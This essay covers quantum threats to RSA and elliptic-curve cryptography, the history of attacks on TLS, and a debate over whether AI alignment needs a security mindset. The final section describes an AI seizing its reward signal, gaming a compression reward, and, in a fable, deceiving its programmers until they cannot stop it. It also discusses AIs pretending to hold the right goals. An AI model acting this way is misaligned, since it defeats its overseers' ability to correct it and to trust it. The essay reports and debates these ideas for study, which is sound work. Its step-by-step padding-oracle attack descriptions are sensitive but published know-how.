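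In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number m, and the public key is a point Q, which the owner gets by adding together m copies of a known point P. For any integers a and b, the sum aP + bQ stays the same when a increases by m and b decreases by 1. Shor's algorithm can find this pattern, which reveals m.

Longer keys don't help much. Gidney (2025), *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, estimates that going from 2048 to 4096 bits roughly doubles the number of *qubits* (the quantum counterpart of bits) needed and makes the calculation about six times longer.

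Ciphers such as AES have no known pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, which gains little in practice. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that it also doesn't threaten Bitcoin mining, a brute-force search for suitable hashes.

AES still can't protect a recorded web session. The browser and the website use a public-key method to agree on an AES key, and the recording includes that exchange. An attacker who breaks the exchange with Shor's algorithm gets the AES key and can read everything that followed. A disk encrypted with AES under a strong password is much safer because it involves no public-key exchange.

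### Why signatures can wait

A quantum computer would also let an attacker forge signatures and pass off malicious software as a genuine update, as a Google policy analyst warned in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. But the attacker can't forge anything until he has the computer, and if everyone has stopped accepting the old signatures by then, the ones he recorded in 2026 are useless.

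This works only where somebody can make the change. Babbush and colleagues estimate that more than 1.7 million bitcoin sit in an old type of account whose public key is visible to everyone. The owners would have to move the coins to safer accounts, but many have lost their private keys or abandoned the money. Whoever first has a suitable quantum computer could take the coins that remain.

### Mosca's inequality

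Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the timing problem to a sum. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to change to new encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 15 years, needs 8 years to migrate, and faces a quantum computer in 12 years. Then x + y is 23, which is 11 more than z. Those 11 years are the exposure of the last record sent under the old encryption. Earlier records are exposed for less time:

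| Record sent | Must stay secret until | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years ago | Year 12 | 0 |
| Today | Year 15 | 3 |
| Year 4 | Year 19 | 7 |
| Year 8, just before the change | Year 23 | 11 |
| After the change | 15 years after sending | 0 |

Even if the hospital changed its encryption tonight, records it sent during the past three years would still be exposed for a while if someone had copied them. Data that needs only four years of secrecy would be safe on the original schedule, since 4 + 8 is exactly 12. For signatures, x is effectively zero, so the hospital has four years to spare.

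Eight years may be optimistic. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that, according to NIST, earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years. If this one took 15, signatures would fail as well. But the inequality treats migration as a single event, while an organisation can move its most sensitive traffic first. The hardest number to estimate is z.

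### The shrinking machine

Qubits are unreliable. Most estimates assume about one error per thousand operations, but breaking RSA takes billions of operations without a mistake. Engineers therefore plan to combine many *physical qubits* into one dependable *logical qubit*. Gidney's design needs about 1,400 logical qubits. Each uses 430 physical qubits when idle and 1,352 when active.

Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* estimated in 2019 that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could break a 2048-bit RSA key in eight hours. Six years later, Gidney revised the estimate to under a million qubits running for under a week, without assuming better hardware. He used approximate arithmetic that needs less working space, packed idle qubits more densely, and prepared the most demanding operations in a smaller part of the machine. Most of the reduction in qubits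 came from letting the machine run longer, so the number of qubits multiplied by the running time fell by only about a third. The smaller machine is still a greater threat, because size is a large part of what makes these machines hard to build.

Gidney saw no way to remove another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. Three groups have since changed them:

- Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, pack many logical qubits into each block of physical ones. This requires connections between qubits that aren't neighbours.
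- Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use a similar method with atoms that lasers hold and move around. Such machines are small but slow.
- Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, rely on a type of qubit that rarely suffers one of the two main kinds of error. Their main figure allows about one such error per qubit in 100 years, far beyond anything yet measured. If the errors came about once an hour, the machine for RSA would need 45,000 qubits, roughly twice as many.

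| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå (2019) | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney (2025) | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Webster and colleagues (February 2026) | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Cain and colleagues (March 2026) | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| Cain and colleagues (March 2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days |
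| Babbush and colleagues (March 2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues (October 2026) | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues (October 2026) | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | 1 hour |

The design that needs the fewest qubits won't necessarily be built first. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, think that half a million qubits on a simple flat grid may be easier to build than a much smaller device with connections nobody has demonstrated on such chips. Google builds flat grids, so it has a stake in this comparison, as do the companies behind the three rival designs.

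Quantum computers may well break elliptic-curve cryptography before RSA. Against ordinary computers, a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is at least as strong as an RSA key eight times longer, which is why designers preferred it. That advantage disappears against a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, which needs less computation to break the shorter key.

Google also tried to show what resources its attack would need without publishing the attack. Babbush and colleagues withheld their quantum circuits and released a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a reader that a claim is true without revealing why. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that gave the right answers on 9,000 test inputs. They derived the inputs by hashing the circuit, much as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, so that they couldn't choose easy ones.

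The secrecy gained perhaps three months, because in June *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) openly described circuits that needed comparable resources. Google's faster version needed 70 million *Toffoli gates*, the operations that largely determine the running time. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) was citing a claim of 25 to 28 million by a company called Initio Intelligence. For RSA, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search for better circuits and cut Gidney's gate count by up to 79 per cent. It didn't work out how many physical qubits these circuits would need.

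Nobody can run any of these designs yet. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the largest devices have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and experiments have produced at most about a hundred logical ones.

### Who has switched

The replacements have existed since August 2024, when NIST published its first post-quantum standards. In June 2026 the White House ordered federal agencies to move faster. They must protect key agreement in their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. NIST's roadmap, published in October, deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 (users may continue at their own risk) and disallows them after 2035.

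Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* lists other governments' plans for moving to post-quantum encryption. Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan are aiming for about 2035, with earlier dates for critical systems. In 2027, France's cybersecurity agency will stop evaluating products that lack post-quantum encryption, and it expects trusted products to be available by 2030. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, are aiming for 2029.

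These dates don't end the exposure. If an agency uses the old method in late 2030 to send a message that must stay secret for 15 years, and a quantum computer that can break that method arrives in 2035, the message could be readable for the last ten of those years.

Web browsing has moved to post-quantum encryption much faster than the deadlines require. During 2025 the post-quantum share of human web traffic through Cloudflare rose from 29 per cent (InfoQ, 2025) to 52 per cent (heise online's *Cloudflare Report*). TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) puts the share of all requests, including those from bots, at 57 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32 per cent a year earlier. A few browser makers and Cloudflare could make the switch without asking millions of website owners to do anything.

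The figure covers only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare, and it does not cover signatures. The data may then travel to the website's own server with older protection. Progress is slower elsewhere. Only 8 per cent of the servers that administrators reach through SSH support post-quantum methods, according to Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. ITPro's *Quantum threats* reports a survey by the certificate company DigiCert in which 7 per cent of firms had deployed quantum-safe certificates.

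### Is anyone harvesting?

The public evidence is indirect. Ferguson cites the documents Edward Snowden leaked, which describe large British and American programmes for collecting internet traffic. He also points to incidents in which traffic took unexplained routes through China, and to the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon. These cases show that states can collect traffic on a large scale, but not that anyone is storing it for a quantum computer. Ferguson says that such schemes haven't been confirmed. A 2023 warning from three American agencies, quoted in Wiley Rein's *Migrating From Traditional Algorithms To Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), says only that attackers "could" be targeting sensitive information now. The chair of a European standards committee is less careful, and says in Computer Weekly's *Shrinking PQC timeline highlights immediate risk to data security* (2026) that adversaries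 are already doing it.

The lack of direct evidence that anyone is archiving encrypted messages isn't very reassuring, since an eavesdropper can copy traffic without disturbing it and a spy agency would have no reason to announce its archive.

Sceptics have a better argument about timing. Even the smallest design, a slower version of Cain and colleagues' machine with about 10,000 qubits, is eight to ten times the size of today's largest devices, and size isn't the only obstacle. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) criticises published estimates for using one convenient error rate instead of the range measured in laboratories. A 2022 study cited in *Quantum Horizon* estimated that breaking an elliptic-curve key within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030 either, but he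 supports NIST's deadlines because he doesn't want security to depend on slow progress.

The cost of storage is a weak objection. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) estimates that keeping 1 per cent of global traffic would cost around a billion dollars a year at commercial rates, which a large state could afford. Decryption is a more serious constraint. Modern web connections use a fresh key for each session, so the attacker needs a separate quantum calculation for each one. At 18 minutes per key, the faster of Google's two estimates, one machine could break about 29,000 keys a year, compared with 36 at ten days per key. Cloudflare alone handles some 81 million web requests a second, although many of them share a connection.

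The first owners of such a machine would therefore have to choose their targets. They might spend ten days of machine time on an embassy's messages, but they wouldn't spend it on an old shopping order. Defenders can increase the machine time needed by changing keys more often within a long session, which forces the attacker to run the algorithm again for each new key. As more people switch to post-quantum encryption, the attacker can store less traffic. The opening messages of a connection show which method it uses, so he can discard the post-quantum sessions.

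## Did thirty years of attacks make TLS secure?

The key exchange that an eavesdropper would have to break is part of *Transport Layer Security* (TLS), the protocol used for every web address that begins with "https". TLS lets a browser check that it has reached the right website, encrypts what the two send each other and detects tampering. A connection starts with a *handshake*, in which the browser and server choose a version of the protocol and a set of encryption methods, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and both sides compute the same keys. They then send everything else in encrypted records.

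Netscape, an early browser company, designed the protocol in the 1990s under the name SSL. Paterson's *TLS* calls the first version "broken at birth", and Netscape never released it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, took over the protocol in 1996 and renamed it TLS.

| Version | Published | Retired by the IETF |
|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 | 1995 | 2011 |
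| SSL 3.0 | 1996 | 2015 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | 2021 |
| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | 2021 |
| TLS 1.2 | 2008 | Still in use |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | Current version |

TLS 1.3 has no publicly known practical break that affects ordinary web browsing. Achieving that took more than patching, because two flaws from the 1990s kept coming back for almost twenty years until the IETF removed the mechanisms that caused them.

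### Reading a byte from the padding

CBC, the old method of encrypting long messages, works on whole blocks, so the sender has to fill up the last one. Under a common rule, each padding byte holds the number of bytes added, so three empty bytes become 3, 3, 3. (TLS uses one less than that number, which makes no difference here.) The receiver decrypts the message, checks the padding and removes it. In 2002, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that if a server reveals whether the padding was valid, an attacker can decrypt messages without the key.

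To decrypt a CBC block, the server runs the cipher backwards and XORs the result with the previous ciphertext block. Suppose an attacker has captured a block and wants its last byte:

1. He puts a block of his own in front of the captured one and sends both to the server.
2. The server runs the cipher backwards on the captured block, XORs the result with the attacker's block and checks the padding.
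3. If the server reports bad padding, he changes the last byte of his block and tries again. One of the 256 possible values makes the final byte come out as 1, which is valid padding.
4. Say the value that worked was 01101001. XORing it with 1 gives 01101000, which must be what the cipher produced in step 2.
5. He XORs that with the last byte of the ciphertext block that really came before the captured one. If that byte was 00001101, the answer is 01100101, the letter "e".

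To find the next byte, the attacker makes the last byte decrypt to 2 and tries values until the byte before it also decrypts to 2. An eight-byte block takes about 1,024 tries on average, however strong the cipher is.

TLS was open to this attack because the sender computed a *message authentication code* (MAC), a checksum that only someone with the key can produce, before adding padding and encrypting everything. The receiver therefore had to process the padding before it could check the MAC, so an attacker's altered messages reached the padding check. TLS 1.0 even had separate error codes for bad padding and a bad MAC, which OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004) calls "a bad idea".

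Vaudenay didn't consider the attack very practical against TLS, because a padding error ended the session and the next session had a new key. He still proposed authenticating the padded message and checking the authentication before the padding. A reply to an *OpenSSL Security Advisory* on these attacks cited a 2002 paper in which John Black and Hector Urtubia argued for *authenticated encryption*, a single scheme that encrypts a message and detects any change to it.

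The IETF kept the old order and tried to hide the result of the padding check. Under TLS 1.1, a server gave the same error for bad padding as for a bad MAC, and it computed a MAC even when the padding was bad so that both replies took about the same time. The IETF knew that a small timing difference remained but didn't believe anyone could exploit it.

### Lucky Thirteen and POODLE

AlFardan and Paterson exploited it in 2013. TLS often built its MAC from SHA-1, which reserves 9 bytes at the end of its last 64-byte block for its own use, so 55 bytes of data fit into one block and 56 bytes need two. TLS also adds a 13-byte header before computing the MAC. If an attacker sends 64 bytes of encrypted data, 20 of them are taken as the MAC, which leaves 44 for the message and its padding:

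| Padding the server finds | Bytes it hashes | Blocks needed |
|---|---|---|
| None that is valid | 13 + 44 = 57 | 2 |
| 1 byte | 56 | 2 |
| 2 bytes | 55 | 1 |

The MAC's key adds the same number of blocks in every case. The server therefore finishes a few hundred clock cycles sooner, well under a microsecond, when there are two bytes of valid padding. Network noise hides this difference in a single reply, but averaging many replies reveals it. An attacker on the same local network needed about 8.4 million sessions to recover a whole block. With a malicious script running in the victim's browser, the attacker could recover some login cookies, the secrets that keep a user logged in, using about 8,200 sessions per byte. Random delays don't prevent the attack, because they average out too.

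AlFardan and Paterson called this a flaw in the specification rather than a bug in particular programs. Paterson had also co-written a 2011 proof that TLS encrypted its records securely, assuming an attacker can't tell why decryption failed. Servers that followed the standard's advice did not meet that assumption. Van der Merwe (2018) reports in *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* that closing the timing gap took roughly 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS software. Researchers later found variants of the attack that still worked against some programs.

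The following year, *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) described an attack on SSL 3.0, where only the last byte of padding has a fixed meaning and the rest can be anything. The attacker's script in the victim's browser sends requests of a chosen length, so that each ends in a full block of padding. The attacker replaces that block with a copy of the block that holds the login cookie. The server accepts the result if the copied block's last byte decrypts to 15, which occurs about once in 256 tries and reveals one byte of the cookie. Each failure ends the session, but the browser opens another and sends the same cookie again, so Vaudenay's reason for doubting the attack no longer applied.

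By then, SSL 3.0 was eighteen years old and nearly everyone had a newer version. But some faulty servers failed when a browser offered a new version, so browsers retried with older ones. An attacker who controlled the network could interrupt each attempt until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0. Möller and colleagues found no reasonable workaround for the flaw in SSL 3.0's encryption and recommended switching the protocol off. For people who couldn't, they recommended marking retried handshakes so that an updated server could refuse an unnecessary fallback.

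### Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA

In the original handshake, the browser picked a 48-byte secret, padded it in a standard format, encrypted it with the server's RSA key and sent it. Both sides then derived their session keys from the secret. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher found that if a server reported when a decrypted message was badly padded, an attacker could use those reports to recover the secret.

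His attack works because anyone who has the RSA ciphertext of an unknown number m can make the ciphertext of s × m for any s. A correctly formatted number begins with the bytes 0 and 2, so it lies in a narrow range. Whenever the server accepts s × m, the attacker learns that the remainder of s × m after division by the RSA number falls in that range, and he can discard most of the remaining candidates for m. After perhaps a million carefully chosen attempts, only one candidate is left.

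OAEP would have been a safer replacement for the padding format, but the IETF kept the old format for compatibility with earlier versions. TLS 1.0 required servers to continue with a random secret when the format was wrong, so that the handshake would fail later without revealing why. In February 2015, Sheffer, Holz and Saint-Andre wrote in *Summarizing Known Attacks on Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram TLS (DTLS)* that TLS 1.0 had mitigated the attack. Four months later, a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) explained that the fix had stopped the leak through error messages but created a possible leak through timing, which TLS 1.2 addressed.

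The attack came back through an older version of the protocol in 2016. Many organisations had left SSL 2.0 switched on, especially on mail servers, because they thought weak encryption was better than none. CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* reports that security professionals saw no threat in this, because modern browsers wouldn't use SSL 2.0. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could still use it. If a mail server shared its RSA key with a website, the attacker could record about 1,000 of the website's TLS handshakes and send altered copies of the encrypted secrets to the mail server over 40,000 SSL 2.0 connections. This and 2^50 steps of computation were enough to decrypt one of the recorded connections. According to *DROWN*, the attack takes less than eight hours and costs $440, and 33 per cent of HTTPS servers were vulnerable.

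A year later, the original attack still worked against almost a third of the 100 most popular web domains. Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2017), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, found vulnerable products from at least eight vendors and projects, and used the attack to sign a message with Facebook's private key. The standard's countermeasure was evidently too hard to implement. Under TLS 1.2, programmers had to continue with a random secret after an error and avoid leaking the error through timing, log files or "other channels", which nobody can check completely. Böck and colleagues recommended no longer using RSA encryption for key exchange.

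### The price of compatibility

POODLE and DROWN depended on old versions that their victims did not want to use. Two attacks published in 2015, *FREAK* and *Logjam*, exploited weak options within a version. In the 1990s, American export rules limited the strength of encryption in products sold abroad, so early SSL and TLS included "export-grade" options with 512-bit keys. Many servers still accepted these options twenty years later.

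Logjam attacks Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each side sends a number computed from its own secret and both arrive at the same key. The strength of the exchange depends on the size of a prime that the server sends. An attacker on the network changes the browser's request for normal Diffie–Hellman to the export kind, and the server replies with a signed 512-bit prime. The signature doesn't cover which kind of exchange the server was asked for, so the browser accepts the short prime as an ordinary reply. At the end of the handshake, both sides check that they saw the same messages, but the keys for that check come from the weak exchange, so an attacker who breaks the exchange quickly enough can forge the check. The attacker can do most of the work in advance for each prime and then reuse it. FREAK was a similar attack on RSA that relied on faulty programs that accepted a weak key they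 hadn't requested.

The IETF had dropped export-grade options from TLS 1.1 in 2006, so van der Merwe blames the people who kept them running. But David Wagner and Bruce Schneier had described a related attack on SSL 3.0 in 1996. Other warnings went unheeded for almost as long:

| Weakness | Public warning | Attack on TLS | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBC records start from a predictable value | 1995 | BEAST, 2011 | 16 |
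| An answer to one option can pass for another | 1996 | Logjam, 2015 | 19 |
| Compressed length gives clues to the content | 2002 | CRIME, 2012 | 10 |
| The MAC doesn't cover the padding | 2002 | Lucky Thirteen, 2013 | 11 |
| MD5 has collisions | 2004 | SLOTH, 2016 | 12 |

Some responses to attacks created new problems. After BEAST, many sites switched from CBC to the stream cipher RC4, whose output was already known to be slightly uneven. Researchers used that unevenness to recover passwords and cookies, and the IETF banned RC4 from TLS in 2015. TLS 1.2 newly allowed signatures that used MD5 alone, several years after MD5 was broken. The RFC Editor, which publishes the IETF's standards, lists twelve later documents that amend TLS 1.2.

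In work with Paterson, van der Merwe calls this cycle "design-release-break-patch". TLS's developers and users often waited for a working attack before acting, and then patched that attack instead of replacing the weak construction. She argues that reforming the CBC construction early would have taken less work overall. She also acknowledges that TLS was very widely deployed, that users were slow to update, and that before 2008 researchers had few tools for analysing such a complicated protocol.

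### Building TLS 1.3

The IETF began drafting TLS 1.3 in 2014 and reversed the order to "design-break-fix-release". It removed RSA key exchange, CBC, RC4, compression, MD5 signatures and renegotiation, which let the two sides repeat the handshake mid-connection. Only authenticated encryption remains, so the receiver rejects an altered record before looking at its padding. *Possible timing attack on TLS 1.3 padding mechanism* (Gillmor, 2018) was part of a discussion about whether the new padding could leak information through timing. Any such leak should reveal only the length of genuine messages, because altered ones never reach the padding check. The server also signs the whole handshake so far, including the browser's original request, which prevents the substitution behind Logjam.

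These removals caused problems for some users. With RSA key exchange, anyone who held the server's private key could decrypt recorded traffic, and banks used this to monitor their own networks. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* reproduces an objection from Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of an American financial industry group. The working group left RSA key exchange out anyway.

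Academic teams analysed the drafts as they appeared. Some wrote security reductions by hand, which was easier because the designers had separated the handshake's keys from those that protect the data. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks protocols. The researcher describes each message and each party's steps as rules, then states a property, for example that only the two parties know the key. Tamarin searches for a sequence of events that violates the property, given an attacker who can read, alter, delete and replay messages across any number of connections. If the search finishes, it yields either an attack or a proof that no such attack exists in the model. Tamarin treats the encryption as perfect, so it would not have found Lucky Thirteen.

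Draft 10 passed. Cremers and colleagues then added a feature the working group was planning, which let a server ask for the user's certificate after the handshake. They found that an attacker could use it to impersonate the user. The next draft included the feature with a fix. No one had to update a browser, because no finished product used the feature yet.

Analysis didn't remove every known risk. A returning browser can send data in its very first message, which saves a round trip, but an attacker can record and resend that message. If it contains an order, a careless shop might process it twice. After Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues described such a replay in draft 18, the working group added a warning and kept the feature. The group still analyses proposed changes, and in June 2026 participants on its mailing list were discussing the robustness of post-quantum key exchange (Lee (2026),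 in *FATT Chance*).

### Flaws found since, and ordinary bugs

In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found a flaw in the design of TLS 1.3, which they named *Selfie*. It affects devices that share a key in advance instead of using certificates. If a device can act as both client and server, an attacker can send the device's own messages back to it. The device then completes a handshake with itself but treats its partner as the other party. The published proofs didn't rule out this attack because their models didn't cover the case. Web browsing is unaffected, since websites identify themselves with certificates, and device makers can prevent the attack by tying each key to fixed client and server roles.

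The older versions are probably a bigger worry. TLS 1.3 removed RSA key exchange, but Tibor Jager, Jörg Schwenk and Juraj Somorovsky pointed out in 2015 that a server offering TLS 1.3 might still accept RSA key exchange under an older version with the same key. If an attacker could use Bleichenbacher's method to forge the server's signature before the connection timed out, he could impersonate the server to a TLS 1.3 browser.

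Heartbleed, probably the most famous TLS vulnerability, was a bug in the OpenSSL library rather than a flaw in the protocol. TLS has an optional message that asks the other side to repeat some data, to confirm that the connection is alive. OpenSSL didn't check whether the stated length matched the data, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, sometimes including private keys. The OpenSSL developers fixed it in 2014 by adding a length check. No proof about the protocol would have caught the error, though a proof about OpenSSL's code could have. ROBOT falls between a protocol flaw and a coding error, because the programs were faulty but the standard had made correct programs very hard to write.

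### Why trial and error worked

TLS could improve through repeated failure partly because sites and users could recover from most of the failures. Most attacks recovered a cookie or a password, which a site can cancel, and many needed thousands of connections and an attacker on the same network. AlFardan and Paterson didn't think their Lucky Thirteen attack posed a significant danger to ordinary users. After Heartbleed, server operators could issue new keys. Recovery wasn't possible when an attack exposed messages that had to stay secret for years.

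Publishing the flaws also mattered, and the people who found them usually told the affected companies first. Opera released a patch for Lucky Thirteen five days before the paper appeared, and OpenSSL released one the day after. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who received advance notice, wrote in ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) that the researchers "did everything right". AlFardan and Paterson defended publication by arguing that only powerful, working attacks had ever persuaded people to give up weak options. A decrypted cookie also made it hard to dispute that the protocol had failed. As with AES, the public record leaves out any attacks that intelligence agencies kept secret.

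Finally, the software at both ends of a connection could be replaced. Browsers update automatically, and most servers run one of a handful of TLS programs. The handshake negotiates a version, so new software could work with old software during the change, but this also made downgrade attacks possible. Replacement was still slow. In a survey that van der Merwe cites, about 90 per cent of sites supported TLS 1.0 in February 2018, and 3.5 per cent still supported SSL 2.0. Firewalls and similar devices between the two ends also caused delays. In trials of TLS 1.3, some of them dropped connections they didn't recognise, so the working group made the new handshake look like an old one.

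## Who is the adversary in AI alignment?

Attacks on TLS come from people trying to read or forge messages. AI developers also face human attackers, such as users who try to get chatbots to ignore their safeguards. But alignment researchers worry mostly about the AI system itself, which nobody intends to build as an adversary. How useful cryptography is as a model for alignment therefore depends on whether the adversary is a person or the AI system.

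### The case for a security mindset

Yudkowsky (2016), in *AI Alignment*, compared alignment to three other problems. Rockets are difficult because huge stresses break things that would hold in ordinary engineering, and space probes are difficult because a faulty one may be out of reach for repair. He said alignment is also "sort of like" cryptography because an intelligent search may favour unusual paths that the designers never considered. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares again compared alignment to space probes and computer security, and added nuclear reactors.

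The search Yudkowsky has in mind is an AI system's own search for the best way to reach its goal. His main example in *AI safety mindset* is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI does whatever will bring it the largest reward signal. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to train the behaviour they wanted. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get even more reward by taking control of the signal from them. AIXI would then be acting as its definition requires, not malfunctioning.

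Another AI researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber, suggested that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its observations would take up science and art. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI could earn much more of that reward by building machines that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key. Encrypted zeros look random, so the AI could hardly compress them until it saw the key, and then it could compress them to almost nothing.

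An ordinary engineer needs one design that works, but a security engineer needs a design that withstands every attack the enemy can make. However many attacks have failed, the next one may succeed. Yudkowsky wants alignment researchers to work to the same standard and presume every proposal flawed, including their own, until it has survived sustained attack. Some of his reasons have nothing to do with adversaries. Most earlier proposals have failed to solve the whole problem, and engineers have practice building bridges, but nobody has practice building an AI smarter than people.

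In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. Someone with a security mindset tries to remove the assumptions that an attack could exploit. Yudkowsky once discussed how to stop an AI system from improving itself too far overnight, while nobody was watching. When the other person said they thought such fast improvement was unlikely, Yudkowsky answered that the design shouldn't depend on that guess. The system could measure its own improvement and, past a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer had checked it. As long as the measurement worked, the speed of the improvement wouldn't matter.

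However, Yudkowsky says that an aligned AI would not be an adversary, and he wants developers to go to almost any length to avoid having to outwit an AI. If a program is searching for ways to hurt people, its programmers have already made a mistake, even if they expect the search to find nothing.

### The wrong goal, or the right goal pursued too well

An early reader of Yudkowsky's page, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, objected that it treated two different worries as one:

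- Developers train a system to pursue a goal, it pursues exactly that goal, and they don't like the result. AIXI is an example.
- Developers train a system to pursue one goal, and it acquires another that happened to earn the same rewards in training.

Christiano thought it sensible to assume that a powerful system will pursue its stated goal very thoroughly. He also expected most serious people to accept that a system could acquire the wrong goal. But he said that Yudkowsky had asserted, not argued, that this resembles a contest with an intelligent attacker. He found it far more speculative to assume that any impressive use of *gradient descent*, the usual method of training neural networks, might produce a hostile superintelligence.

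He also thought the comparison obscured a tradeoff. In computer security, people weigh the extra work of a precaution against the attacks it prevents, while alignment researchers have to choose which failure to work on. Some approaches would fail because they make AI systems a hundred times as expensive, or because they work only if AI develops in one unlikely way. Christiano preferred to fix problems like these first and become more conservative once it was clearer which approaches could work. He guessed that early cryptographers would have been right to do the same.

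The history of cryptography gives Christiano some support. RSA dates from 1977, several years before Goldwasser and Micali defined what secure public-key encryption should mean, and plain RSA doesn't meet their definition. If its inventors had waited for the definition, they might have delayed a very useful idea. But TLS needed two decades of patching, which shows the danger of releasing a workable idea too early. Christiano's order of work seems reasonable for research, as long as nobody deploys the early ideas where failure would be very harmful.

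Yudkowsky replied that AI systems acquire the wrong goal by default. A system trained to play Go learns to pursue something related to winning, and its developers can bring that goal close enough to winning because so little can happen on a Go board. This is harder in the wider world. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people don't have that as their goal and need some education even to understand it. A sufficiently advanced AI system with the wrong goal might also pretend to have the right one. He compared developers who have fixed every mismatch they noticed to programmers who have fixed every security hole they knew about. Both groups may have missed some, so they should write down their reasoning and let others attack it.

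That is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but it doesn't establish how often training produces a hostile system. His talk gives a better reason to connect the two worries. In a fable, programmers build an AI to make people smile. While it is weak, it does so by improving their lives. When it becomes more capable, it wants to give them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for drugs. It then plans to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, foresees that the programmers will object, and behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it. The AI deceives its makers without ever acquiring a different goal. The fable shows how too much success at a stated goal could create an adversary, though it isn't evidence that real systems will behave this way.

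### Does the training process "think back"?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, rejected the comparison in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Most fields are unlike computer security, he argued, and a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. Training an AI system seemed to him closer to raising a child than to defending a network. Hostile users may try to trick a finished chatbot, but the chatbot itself isn't eager for them to succeed. (A critic replied that parents of small children do use something like a security mindset when they childproof a house.)

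The argument that followed was about whether anything in AI development "thinks back", as a human attacker does. Pope said that training does not, because gradient descent follows fixed mathematical rules and does not try to defeat the developer. His critic agreed, but described training as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the developer's examples, and said that the program it finds might think back. Developers choose the examples and the scoring rule before they know which program they will get, so the critic thought they needed a security mindset when making that choice.

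Pope accepted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. He and the critic still disagreed about how easily training produces a misaligned AI. The critic thought that most combinations of examples and scoring rules would miss the narrow target of an aligned system. Pope thought that developers had already made enormous progress towards hitting it.

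Their disagreement involves the use of evolution as an analogy for AI training. Pope considers it a poor analogy because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to reward. By contrast, AI systems learn about human values from their training text, and developers can penalise behaviour that violates those values. He also argues that people provide another example, since each person forms values by learning from the brain's reward system. Another reader objected that developers can penalise only behaviour that appears in training. Ice cream didn't exist when human tastes evolved, so evolution could not have selected against eating it. AI systems may encounter their own equivalents of ice cream after training.

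The comparison with cryptography can't settle how often this will happen. Someone would have to find out by studying trained systems.

### What an imagined attacker is good for

Developers can learn from attacks on a system even if they don't expect anyone to attack it in use. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking defences of neural networks, has argued that searching for a system's worst inputs is a way to estimate its worst case, which random tests may never reach. As with ciphers, though, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough.

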